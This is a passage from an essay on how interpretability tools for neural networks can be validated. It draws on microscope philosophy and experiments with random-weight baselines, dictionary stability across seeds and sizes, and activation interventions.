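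Yin and Ling (2026) found in *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems* that the bias remains when the data contain a weak real signal, and that averaging more observations can stabilise the false structure without removing it. *Structure from Noise* (2025) describes how the problem can also begin before averaging, when software that uses a template to pick out molecules finds them in pictures of pure noise.

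This was a practical concern in 2013, when a journal published a structure of an HIV molecule. Researchers then disputed, in four more papers in the same journal, whether the images contained the molecule or only noise.

The sparsity assumption built into sparse dictionaries can act like a template, so a latent that becomes more stable with more training data is not necessarily more real.

### Networks with random weights

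For interpretability tools, an obvious blank is a network with random weights. It has the same architecture as the trained network and processes the same inputs, but it has learned nothing.

Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran this test in 2018 on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's answer. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts, the maps could still look plausible after the researchers randomised the classifier's weights. A map that mostly traces the outline of a bird will look sensible whatever the classifier does, because the outline comes from the photograph.

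Similarly, in 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse dictionaries on the activations of transformers with random weights and found latents that looked interpretable. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that in several settings the overall scores were close to those for trained transformers.

Even in a random network, each token has its own list of numbers, so a latent can respond to the token "Paris" and nothing else. The examples that activate it most strongly will all contain "Paris", and the label "Paris" will correctly predict when the latent is active. A good label therefore doesn't show that the latent matches anything the network learned.

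### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues, whose dictionaries recovered few planted features, also ran a different kind of blank, in which they kept the trained network and randomised part of the dictionary. This tests whether a good score depends on what the dictionary has learned about the network. Using a random network instead tests whether the score depends on the network's own training.

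Each of the three baselines limits what training can change. In the frozen decoder, each latent has a fixed random direction, and training adjusts the encoder, which determines when the latent is active. In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction starts random and can move, but its cosine similarity to the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more. In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine what a latent responds to are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the threshold and the decoder.

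They compared these with fully trained dictionaries on three tests:

- For interpretability, a language model writes a label from a latent's strongest examples. A second model uses the label to predict which of 100 passages activate the latent.
- For probing, the researchers look for the single latent that best indicates a concept, such as the topic of a news article. Guessing scores 0.50.
- For editing, they swap latent values to change one fact, for example so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that its people speak French. The score averages how often the intended change happens and how often the other facts stay the same.

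The baselines nearly matched the trained dictionaries, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the last two figures come from different baselines, as the results for one dictionary design on the open model Gemma-2-2B show:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
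| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matched the trained dictionaries on everything. Across two models and several settings, the trained dictionaries were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, not zero, because it leaves every other fact alone even though it fails to make the intended change. One frozen dictionary for Llama-3-8B failed completely, explaining none of the variance and scoring exactly 0.50 for probing, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, close to the trained dictionary's 0.527. On that model, the editing test barely distinguished a working dictionary from a useless one. On Gemma's middle layer, the gap between 0.72 and the frozen decoder's 0.55 is large.

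The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a feature at right angles to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that soft-frozen directions have practically no chance of matching a given feature closely, but a partial match may be enough to do well on the tests. Their stricter version, which requires a similarity of 0.95, is more persuasive. It limits the similarity with a perpendicular feature to 0.31, yet the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

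The interpretability result seems the weakest of the three. That test concerns when a latent is active, which depends on the encoder, and both decoder baselines have a trained encoder. The frozen-encoder baseline is therefore the better control for this test, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse dictionaries, which seems fair. A probing score of 0.72 is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the network's features when random directions get 0.69. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and comparing the scores test by test. They did not try this on transcoders, so their results don't show how attribution graphs would do.

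### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes making such comparisons a general rule. It treats an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate, like the result of an opinion poll. Researchers derive the explanation from a limited sample, so they should report how uncertain it is. They should also state which questions it is supposed to answer, what kinds of explanation they considered and how they measure its errors. They should then test it against alternatives, such as the possibility that a random network would have given the same result.

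For that last test, they apply the same method to the real network and to B randomised copies, then calculate

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 copies match the real network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are enough to reach the usual 5% threshold.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tries this on probes, simple classifiers that predict some property of a text from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly beat the randomised copies. This shows that beating a guess is too easy a test. It doesn't prove that the layers that failed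 the harder test learned nothing about sentiment or grammar, and for sentiment the later layers did show a growing advantage over the randomised copies.

The proposal sensibly exempts exploratory work, since a researcher looking for ideas shouldn't have to test each one first. It also acknowledges that blanks cannot decide between two incompatible explanations if both fit the real network equally well and fit every random network worse.

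*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses knockoffs to limit false discoveries among latents. A knockoff is an artificial partner for a real latent. It has the same correlations with the other latents but is generated without using the labels to be predicted. Enkhbayar trained one classifier on both the real latents and their knockoffs, then scored each latent by the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.

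A useless latent is as likely to score below zero as above it. The number of latents that score below −t is therefore an estimate of how many useless ones score above t by luck. The method finds the lowest t for which this estimate, plus one, is at most 10% of the number of latents scoring above t, and selects those latents.

Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active latents in a dictionary for the small model Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The method selected 129 latents, and on average at most about 13 of these should be false hits. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% carry no relevant signal. This does not follow, because the method limits false hits but not misses.

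The 10% limit is also less certain than it sounds, because it depends on the knockoffs having the same distribution as the real latents. Enkhbayar used a bell curve, but latents are often exactly zero and never negative. The test covered only one task and one random seed.

Even a perfect knockoff protects only against chance results. Reviews contain words like "awful" and "delightful", so some latents from a random network could pass the test legitimately.

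### What a fair blank would keep

The salmon was a better blank than a random network is. Nothing in the fish depended on the photographs, so every active voxel was a false positive. A random network, however, produces different activations for different words. A probe can correctly read parts of speech from those activations, because a word's part of speech doesn't depend on whether the network was trained. The result is misleading only if a researcher takes it as evidence of what the network learned.

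*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates some of these sources in an experiment on place names. The model Pythia-160m turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, before the first layer processes it. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the places' latitude and longitude. The figure fell to about 38% after the embeddings passed through layers with random weights. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the last layers. Much of the information about location was therefore already in the embeddings, and the trained layers added a little.

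Each blank removes something different, so a positive reading on it has a different meaning:

| Blank | What it keeps | What a positive reading suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | The analysis finds patterns by chance |
| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the text | The structure comes from the text |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | What the network learned about single tokens | The structure doesn't need trained layers |
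| Partly trained network | What the network learned early on | The structure doesn't depend on later training |
| Dictionary with frozen parts | The trained network | The score doesn't depend on training those parts |

A fair blank removes the structure the claim is about and keeps as much of everything else as possible. Cryo-electron microscopy has a good example. In *High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution* (2013), Chen, McMullan and colleagues replaced only the fine detail in their images with noise. The coarse shapes remained, so the computer could still line the images up and average them. Any fine detail in the new average had to come from the procedure, and the researchers could measure how much there was.

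A random network is a fair blank for testing whether a network has learned to combine words, if the property being measured can't be read from the individual words. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a tool that reports who bit whom must use their order. A random network may also preserve some information about order, so the researcher still has to measure how much better the trained network does.

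To test the claim that activations are made of sparse features, a researcher could train a dictionary on random noise that has the same averages and correlations as the real activations but no sparse features. If this dictionary reconstructed the noise about as well as another dictionary reconstructs the real activations, with the same number of active latents, good reconstruction would not be evidence of sparse features.

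Attribution graphs need a different blank, because a graph from a random network would be easy to spot from the network's nonsensical output. A researcher could keep the real prompt, answer and labelled latents, but shuffle which latents the edges connect. A colleague would receive real and shuffled graphs without knowing which were which, group the nodes and describe the mechanism in each. If the descriptions of the shuffled graphs were equally convincing, the explanations would be coming from the labels and not from the edges.

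## Checking one instrument against another

A blank shows what an instrument produces by itself, but researchers still have to decide what to believe in the image of a real specimen. They can examine the specimen with a second instrument that works differently. If both show the same structure, it probably isn't an artifact of either instrument. The strength of this evidence depends on how different the two instruments really are.

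### Dots in blood platelets

Hacking's main example in *Microscopes* comes from his first experience in a laboratory. Under a low-powered electron microscope, small dots are visible in platelets, the small cell fragments that help blood clot. Biologists call the dots dense bodies because they are dense to electrons. They appear without any stain, and they move and change as cells develop or become diseased, so biologists guessed they might have an important role in the blood. But they might also have been artefacts of the electron microscope.

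Hacking's teacher Richard Skaer expected to prove that the dots seen in blood platelets under an electron microscope were artefacts of the instrument. The test used thin slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square. The experimenters photographed the slices with an electron microscope, chose some with striking arrangements of dots, and treated them with a fluorescent stain. They then photographed them with a fluorescence microscope, which records the light the stain gives off. The letters let them find the same piece of the same cell in both photographs. The dots were in the same places, and within five minutes of looking at the pictures Skaer knew he was wrong.

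Hacking calls this the argument from coincidence. Passing electrons through a slice and making it glow are almost unrelated physical processes. If the dots were artefacts, both processes would have had to produce false dots in the same places repeatedly, which he thinks would be a preposterous coincidence. The argument doesn't depend on any theory of what dense bodies are or what they do.

The argument is strong because both microscopes show the dots in the same arrangement. Suppose a slice has five dots, and each could be in any of 100 places. If two unrelated processes each scattered five false dots at random, the arrangements would match in about one slice in 75 million. Agreement only that platelets contain dots would be much weaker evidence, because many faults produce dots.

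However, both microscopes were used on the same slices, so any damage from cutting or mounting them could have appeared in both pictures. The test shows that the electron microscope did not create the structures, which is all Hacking claims for it, but the preparation still could have. The same problem matters for mesosomes, a disputed structure in bacteria. Hacking calls agreement an excellent reason for belief but not a conclusive one, and he also relies on biochemistry and on physically interfering with the specimen.

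Hacking's second argument uses the lettered grid. Its makers draw a large grid in pen and ink, shrink it photographically and deposit metal on the result, which is barely visible to the naked eye. Almost any kind of microscope then shows the letters they drew. Hacking says that anyone who doubts the metal really has this pattern would have to believe that the shrinking failed and that a dozen unrelated kinds of microscope all give the same false image.

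### When two instruments share a mistake

Wimsatt (1981) gave a more general account in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*. He calls a result robust if it stays the same across independent ways of detecting, measuring or deriving it. A researcher compares several independent methods to find what they agree on, then works out how far the agreement extends and explains where it fails. People easily skip the last two steps. Dense bodies, for example, do not show up under every technique, and a full analysis would have to explain why.

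Wimsatt borrows his mathematics from engineering. If an argument has ten steps and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. But if three independent arguments of this kind support the same conclusion, the chance that all three fail is 0.4³, or about 6%, so a few weaker arguments can together be more reliable than a single stronger one.

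Checking one instrument against another works only if their failures are independent. Suppose two instruments each give the wrong answer for 20% of specimens. If their errors are independent, both are wrong for 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of specimens. Now suppose both rely on an assumption that fails for 15% of specimens, and both are wrong whenever it fails. To reach 20% overall, each must also be wrong for about 5.9% of the remaining specimens. If those remaining errors are independent, both instruments are wrong for 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059², or about 15%, of specimens.

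Suppose two instruments are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong together 4% of the time, and a third independent instrument would reduce that to 0.8%. If the two share an assumption that makes them wrong together 15% of the time, adding a third that relies on the same assumption would leave that figure almost unchanged. Nobody could distinguish these cases using the individual error rates, which are 20% in both. Wimsatt uses the term "illusory robustness" for cases where people wrongly presume that methods are independent.

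Methods can share assumptions without harm if the result doesn't depend on them. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* makes this point about theoretical models. Agreement between two models is worthless if it comes from a false assumption they share. To apply this to instruments, a researcher has to know what each instrument's picture depends on.

That requirement partly answers a rival view discussed in *Robustness analysis versus reliable process reasoning* (2014), a review of Robert Hudson's book *Seeing Things*. On this view, scientists should trust a result because they have reason to think the process behind it is reliable. But judging whether two processes could fail together takes much the same knowledge, so it is hard to use either kind of reasoning without some of the other.

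### Instruments that people have made agree

Hacking was arguing against the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who thinks that people can accept a scientific theory without believing its claims about things too small to see. In a 1985 reply, van Fraassen objected that microscopes may agree because people adjusted one to match another, in which case the two do not provide independent evidence. He also found the grid argument circular, because part of the evidence that shrinking preserves the pattern comes from looking at the result through microscopes.

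Van Fraassen (2001), in *Constructive Empiricism Now*, suggests thinking of instruments as engines that create new things to observe rather than as windows onto a hidden world. He compares their images to rainbows. Many people can see and photograph a rainbow, always at an angle of 42 degrees, but there is no coloured arch in the sky. A tree's reflection in water is a picture of something real, which anyone can check by looking at the tree. Nobody can see a microbe without a microscope, so nobody can compare it with its image in the same way. He grants that microscope images, unlike rainbows, can consistently be treated as pictures of real objects, and denies only that anyone has to treat them that way.

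Instruments that share a viewpoint can all mislead in the same way. A thousand cameras on the same hill would all record a rainbow, and adding more would not reveal that it isn't a solid arch. Someone who walked a mile would find that the rainbow had moved, which a solid arch would not do.

Van Fraassen's objection seems weak against the platelet experiment. Microscope makers can adjust two instruments until both show the lettered grid correctly, but this does not determine where either will show dots in a platelet. Skaer also expected the pictures to disagree. The objection would be serious if the experimenters had adjusted the microscopes until the dots matched, or had kept only the slices in which the dots matched.

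The charge of circularity is harder to answer. The makers could shrink the drawing in small steps, starting at a size they can see, and use each instrument only after checking it on a slightly larger grid. But at every step they would assume that the instrument works just beyond the range they have checked. *Ground Truth and Virtual Reality* (2022) calls van Fraassen's reply formally correct but unsatisfying, which seems right.

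*Experience Generalized* (2025) argues that both philosophers give human sight too much importance, and that an instrument should be judged by whether a continuous physical process connects it to the object in a way that lets people infer the object's properties. In ptychography, for example, a computer combines many blurred, slightly shifted images into one sharp picture that no eye could have seen through the microscope. This standard suits interpretability, because nobody can see a feature directly. Sparse dictionaries are connected to the network, since they take its activations as input. But a ptychographer knows the optics that produced the blurred images, whereas a dictionary's user has to assume how the network turned its features into activations.

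Van Fraassen's worry about arranged agreement applies literally to interpretability. Gemma Scope is Google DeepMind's public collection of sparse dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models, and other researchers had successfully matched latents between neighbouring layers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) report learning from DeepMind that every dictionary in the collection had started from the same random seed, which determines a dictionary's starting values. They think the successful matching probably depended on this. Similarly, *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the apparent stability of the archetypal dictionary to shared starting values rather than to its design.

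### The same dictionary trained twice

Paulo and Belrose trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents each on the same part of the small language model Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random seed. Latents have no natural order, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs the latents of the two dictionaries one-to-one and maximizes their total similarity. They ran it separately for the encoder and the decoder. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

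Only 42% of the latents were shared. For a dictionary with 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. The threshold for a match was fairly generous, because a similarity of 0.7 allows two directions to be about 45 degrees apart. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries for Pythia, on average about 35% of the latents in each dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight.

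Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to short pieces of longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second dictionary would not have seen the country-name latent.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the training far more times, producing 96 dictionaries for one layer of the language model GPT-2. They checked how often each latent in one dictionary had a close match in the other 95. The average was about 75%, but few latents were close to it. About half had a match in at least 95% of the dictionaries, and about a tenth in at most 5%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 42%, because this team used a different model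 and smaller dictionaries, and compared only decoder directions.

Removing the latents that did not reappear damaged the reconstruction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable latents also had labels that more often described surface details, such as fragments of words. But they were not just noise, because together their directions covered much the same region of activation space in every dictionary, even though the individual directions differed.

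Gerasimov and colleagues studied why latents can change between training runs by planting 100 features in artificial 32-dimensional activations. They spread 80 of them through the whole space and put the other 20 in a single plane. Repeated training recovered the 80 almost every time, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can reconstruct the points in a plane. Some instability in real dictionaries may have the same cause. If so, it is better to report the region than the individual latents.

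More training makes latents more stable, up to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents closely matched the larger run after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already nearly as good as the larger run's after 5 million, so a dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately long before its latents stabilise. In the GPT-2 experiment, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

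Other results can hold even when the latents change. *PhysSAE* (2026) applied dictionaries to networks that solve physical equations. Matched latents from different seeds had an average similarity of only about 0.35, but the measured localisation of causal effects stayed stable when the researchers retrained the networks themselves. A claim about localisation may therefore be reliable even when a claim about a particular latent is not.

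Repeating a measurement with the same method shows only that the method is consistent. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high will do so every morning. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, dictionaries trained on different amounts of data will eventually agree. One condition is that all the best solutions to the training problem contain the same latents. None of the conditions requires those latents to be features of the network, so the dictionaries could all agree on the wrong answer.

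In the GPT-2 experiment, the most stable dictionary design explained less of the variance than a less stable one. Dictionaries with the older penalty on total activation had 81% stable latents and almost no unstable ones, and they explained 83% of the variance. Dictionaries that kept a fixed 64 latents per token had only 52% stable latents but explained 89%. A designer could reach perfect stability by fixing every direction in advance, but would learn nothing about the network from that stability.

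Recurrence carries some information. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, which served as a blank. Recurrence passed this test because most of the stable latents disappeared, while automatic labels failed it because they could still score well. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, however, recurrence does not confirm what a latent means.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

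Researchers can also vary the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any size gives a canonical set of units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that do not break down into smaller ones. They compared GPT-2 dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and two dictionaries for Gemma 2.

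One test for completeness was to insert latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent had added something the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already contained similar information, which was now included twice. For example, a dictionary with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the 768-latent dictionary had nothing similar. On text where this latent was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59, about twice as much as the larger one's.

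Besides filling gaps, a larger dictionary can combine features that a smaller one keeps separate. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction. A dictionary with six latents can describe a blue square with one latent for blue and one for square. With nine latents, it can have one for every combination. If blue and square are at right angles and each has strength 1, the two separate latents add 2λ to the penalty, while a single "blue square" latent with activation √2 adds only 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favours the combination, even if the network treats colour and shape separately.

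Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second dictionary on the latents' directions instead of on activations. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model given the labels of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled latents from smaller dictionaries. But they explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may still contain something that its parts leave out.

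This is good evidence that making a dictionary larger will not by itself lead to one correct list of units. The network may still have canonical units, and Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* questions whether anyone should expect a single correct division, since biologists study organs, cells and molecules without having to decide which are the real parts of an animal.

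That seems reasonable, but biologists can also explain how cells make up an organ. Researchers who say two dictionaries are both right should likewise be able to explain how the latents in one relate to those in the other. Breaking larger latents into smaller ones is a start for dictionaries of different sizes, and the shared regions are a start for dictionaries trained with different seeds.

### Which comparisons are informative

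Even if dictionaries agreed perfectly with each other, another kind of tool might not find the same things. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, part of a website that grades interpretability claims, has a table for comparing dictionaries with each other, with probes and with analyses of the weights, but the only entry compares one dictionary with another. Researchers have also compared dictionaries with probes on networks that play chess and Othello, but only for a few properties.

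The methods also share assumptions, so not every filled cell would be worth the same:

| Second method | Assumes straight directions | Assumes sparsity | Uses the same texts | Gets labels from the same kind of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary with a new seed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transcoder | Yes | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| Linear probe | Yes | No | Only if the researcher reuses them | Not if people or fixed rules supply the answers |
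| Decomposing the weights | Often | Often | Often | Often |

Checking a sparse autoencoder against a transcoder is a weak test, stronger only than retraining with a new seed. The transcoder learns to predict a different output, but it will probably go wrong in the same way if features are curved or not sparse. The close match between many transcoder latents and single neurons is more interesting, because the neurons existed before anyone trained a dictionary. The match also bears on whether researchers gave up on neurons too early.

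Similar latents in two dictionaries can also receive the same wrong label. Misleading text examples led to the mistaken label "the sum ends in 5" for a latent in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A similar latent in a second dictionary would probably have received the same label from the same texts, and the agreement would have looked like confirmation.

A probe is a better check because it doesn't need sparsity, and its training labels can come from outside the network. For the chess networks, the labels come from the recorded moves, but there is no such record for a concept like deception. Mechanistic Validity notes that a "deception" latent might really respond to formal language with negations. If deceptive passages in the probe's training text also tend to be formal, the probe could learn to detect formality too. The researcher should therefore train the probe on texts that include honest passages in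 formal language and deceptive ones in casual language.

People also compare methods by how useful they are, but this does not show whether the methods have found the same thing. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test of making a model reply in a chosen language. Directions calculated straight from the activations scored 84.5, while directions calculated from a dictionary's latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

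Methods that decompose weights divide the network's trained numbers into simpler pieces. They start from something other than activations, which makes agreement with a dictionary more surprising. But many versions still run text through the network to find which pieces matter, and prefer explanations that use few pieces at a time, so they are less independent than they first seem. A researcher can avoid some of this dependence by reading the weights directly, as Olah's team did for curve detectors. The researcher should use the weights to predict which inputs will activate a latent, and write the prediction down before looking at any examples. Otherwise it is easy to read the weights to fit the label, which produces the kind of agreement that worried van Fraassen.

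## Intervening on what an instrument shows

Two instruments can both detect something in a specimen without showing what it does. To find out, a researcher can change it and see what happens. In interpretability, this means changing one of a network's internal activations and tracking the effects on later activations and the output.

### Needles and electrons

In *Microscopes*, Hacking argues that people learn to see through a microscope by doing things with it, much as a scuba diver learns to see underwater by swimming around. A beginner can't tell a speck of dust from a fruit fly's salivary gland until they start dissecting flies under the lens. Hacking's best example is injecting fluid into one part of a cell. The biologist makes a tiny glass needle under the microscope, watches it jerk through the cell wall, and turns a screw on a plunger visible to the naked eye. Fluid then oozes from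 the tip. If the image showed that part of the cell in the wrong place, the needle would miss it.

Hacking makes a stronger claim about things that scientists use as tools. *Manipulative success and the unreal* (Gelfert, 2003) describes the experiment that persuaded Hacking. Physicists at Stanford were using a superconducting metal ball to look for electric charges smaller than an electron's. They adjusted the ball's charge by spraying it with electrons and with positrons, which have the opposite charge. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them, then they are real". In his view, electrons stopped being hypothetical once physicists could use them to investigate something else.

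It isn't obvious why this should follow. Miller considers five readings of the argument in *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?* On one, the physicists' success would be a miracle if electrons did not exist. On another, physicists cannot help treating their tools as real. The latter seems weaker, because what experimenters have to believe is little evidence of what exists. Researchers who change latents every day may also come to treat them as real out of habit.

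People can also manipulate something successfully while describing it wrongly. They once drained marshes to get rid of the bad air they blamed for malaria, and this often worked because it removed the standing water in which mosquitoes breed. Hacking's view can allow for such mistakes. Ruyant explains in *Extracting Ontological Commitments From Experimental Practice* that a word like "electron" can refer to whatever causes the effects, so its users need to know only a little about that cause. But then a successful manipulation also confirms only a little about the cause. If changing a latent labelled "Texas" changes a model's answer, the latent has some effect on the answer, but it might represent the whole American South.

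Gelfert adds that successful intervention does not show how many kinds of thing are involved. The London police used the name Jack the Ripper for whoever had committed a series of murders, but there could have been several murderers. Gelfert's main counterexamples are quasi-particles, which physicists can manipulate like particles although they are only the combined effect of many real ones. One example is the hole in a semiconductor, a missing electron that moves like a positive charge. Gelfert calls quasi-particles illusions, but that matters little to engineers, who rely on holes to build transistors. Similarly, a latent that mixes parts of several features could help control a model and still be a poor guide to how the model works.

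According to *Making the unreal real*, philosophers have since added to Hacking's criteria, such as whether the thing can be observed and counted. Latents do badly on counting because their number depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have worked this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

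The researchers found evidence that the model used both two-step reasoning and a shortcut. In the attribution graph, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which supported a group labelled "say Austin". Latents for the word "capital" activated a "say a capital" group, which also supported "say Austin". But the graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers had to test the two steps on Claude itself.

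They first suppressed one group at a time by setting its latents to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Suppressing the Dallas group reduced activity in the Texas and "say Austin" groups but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" group reduced "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left the Texas group largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave an answer that was not a capital.

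So the model seems to compute the state and the kind of answer separately, then combine them. Ameisen and colleagues saw a similar separation in their 18-layer model, which completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Suppressing either the Michael Jordan group or the "sport" group strongly affected the answer but had less effect on the other group.

Lindsey and colleagues then tried to change the state. They found the latents for California by replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt. When they suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California ones on the original Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

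This swap is better evidence than the suppression experiments. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) uses the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, one that a hypothesis would very probably not pass so well if it were false. Losing the answer "Austin" after suppressing the Dallas latents is not a severe test, because many kinds of damage to the model could have the same effect. "Sacramento" is much harder to get by accident. If the swap had only made the model name one of the other 49 state capitals at random, it would have named Sacramento about 2% of the time.

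The swap shows that the model can combine a state with a request for its capital, but not how much the model relied on the shortcut when it answered "Austin" without the swap. The California latents might also promote "Sacramento" whatever the question. A researcher could check this by making the same swap in a prompt that asks for the state's largest city, where the answer should become "Los Angeles".

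### Effects that the method guarantees

The way researchers make the change guarantees some of the effects in these experiments. Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder can write to many layers. If researchers added its direction at every layer while the model ran, they could count its effect twice, because a change at layer 2 already affects layer 3.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers and calculate in advance what each MLP layer in the range should output after the latent changes. They hold the outputs at those values, so only the MLP layers after the range respond freely. They also keep the attention patterns from the original run.

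The change therefore has no indirect effects within the range. Suppose latent A contributes 1.2 to the input of latent B. Reversing the sign of A's activation changes this contribution to −1.2, so B's input falls by 2.4. This matches the graph's prediction, but the experiment only repeats the multiplication that produced it. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the method guarantees such direct effects when the range ends at B's layer.

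Suppose the graph also shows that B activates C, and that C makes a certain word more likely. The fall in B is guaranteed, so the real test is whether C and the word respond as predicted. In the Dallas experiment, the fall in the Texas group may have been partly or wholly guaranteed, depending on the layers involved.

A prediction about C can fail because a mechanism that the graph missed outweighs the effect of B, or because the path from A through B to C exists only in the replacement model. Lindsey and colleagues call the second problem mechanistic unfaithfulness. A transcoder learns to match each layer's output, but it may use a different method than the layer does. Similarly, one program might add numbers digit by digit while another looks up the answers in a table. Both give 95 for 36 + 59, but they will respond differently if someone changes a number halfway through.

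Ameisen and colleagues measured this on the 18-layer model. For 20 prompts, they removed each latent in the graph and compared the effects on later latents with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the predicted order was exactly right. Some of this agreement was probably guaranteed, because the patched range covered the two layers after each latent's own.

They also compared the effects of making the same changes in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, or an angle of about 37 degrees. The match became much worse over the following layers, and the effects could differ drastically in size. This is a serious weakness because the method guarantees only the direct effects, and the predictions that most need to be right are often about distant layers.

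Lindsey and colleagues treat effects on the model's output as the most important evidence. When researchers change one latent and measure another, they use the same dictionary for both steps, but they can read an output such as "Sacramento" without a dictionary.

### How large a change

The simplest way to suppress a latent is to set its activation to zero. Ameisen and colleagues found that this often changes the output too little, so they use negative values instead. When they add a latent from another prompt, they often make it much more active than normal. No input gives a latent a negative activation, so these experiments may put the network into states it never reaches by itself.

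Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they need such large changes because their latents capture only part of each mechanism. One of their examples supports this. When the 18-layer model produces the acronym "DAG", the group of latents that promotes the A contains only one latent, while the corresponding group for D contains six. Reversing the A group had only a minor effect on the answer, but changing it five times as strongly had a clear effect.

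But a large change may also work through a route that the model does not normally use, just as a drug at a hundred times its usual dose may affect organs that the usual dose does not. Some of the other swaps that Lindsey and colleagues tried on the Dallas prompt needed larger activations to change the answer. In these cases the new latents represented something other than a US state, and the researchers suggest that such latents may fit less naturally into the mechanism. These swaps still worked, but they are weaker evidence that the model has one general mechanism for finding capitals, because the extra strength may have made up for a connection that the model lacks.

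### When an intervention creates a pathway

In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed that an intervention called subspace patching can activate a pathway that the model was not using. In subspace patching, a researcher runs a model on two inputs and copies the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction from the first run into the second. If the second run's answer changes to fit the first input, the direction seems to carry the relevant information.

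A small example shows how this can mislead. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the right answer is John and −1 if it is Mary, but it has no effect on the rest of the network. The second is 0 on all normal text, but a positive value would make the network answer "John". The activation is therefore (1, 0) for John and (−1, 0) for Mary.

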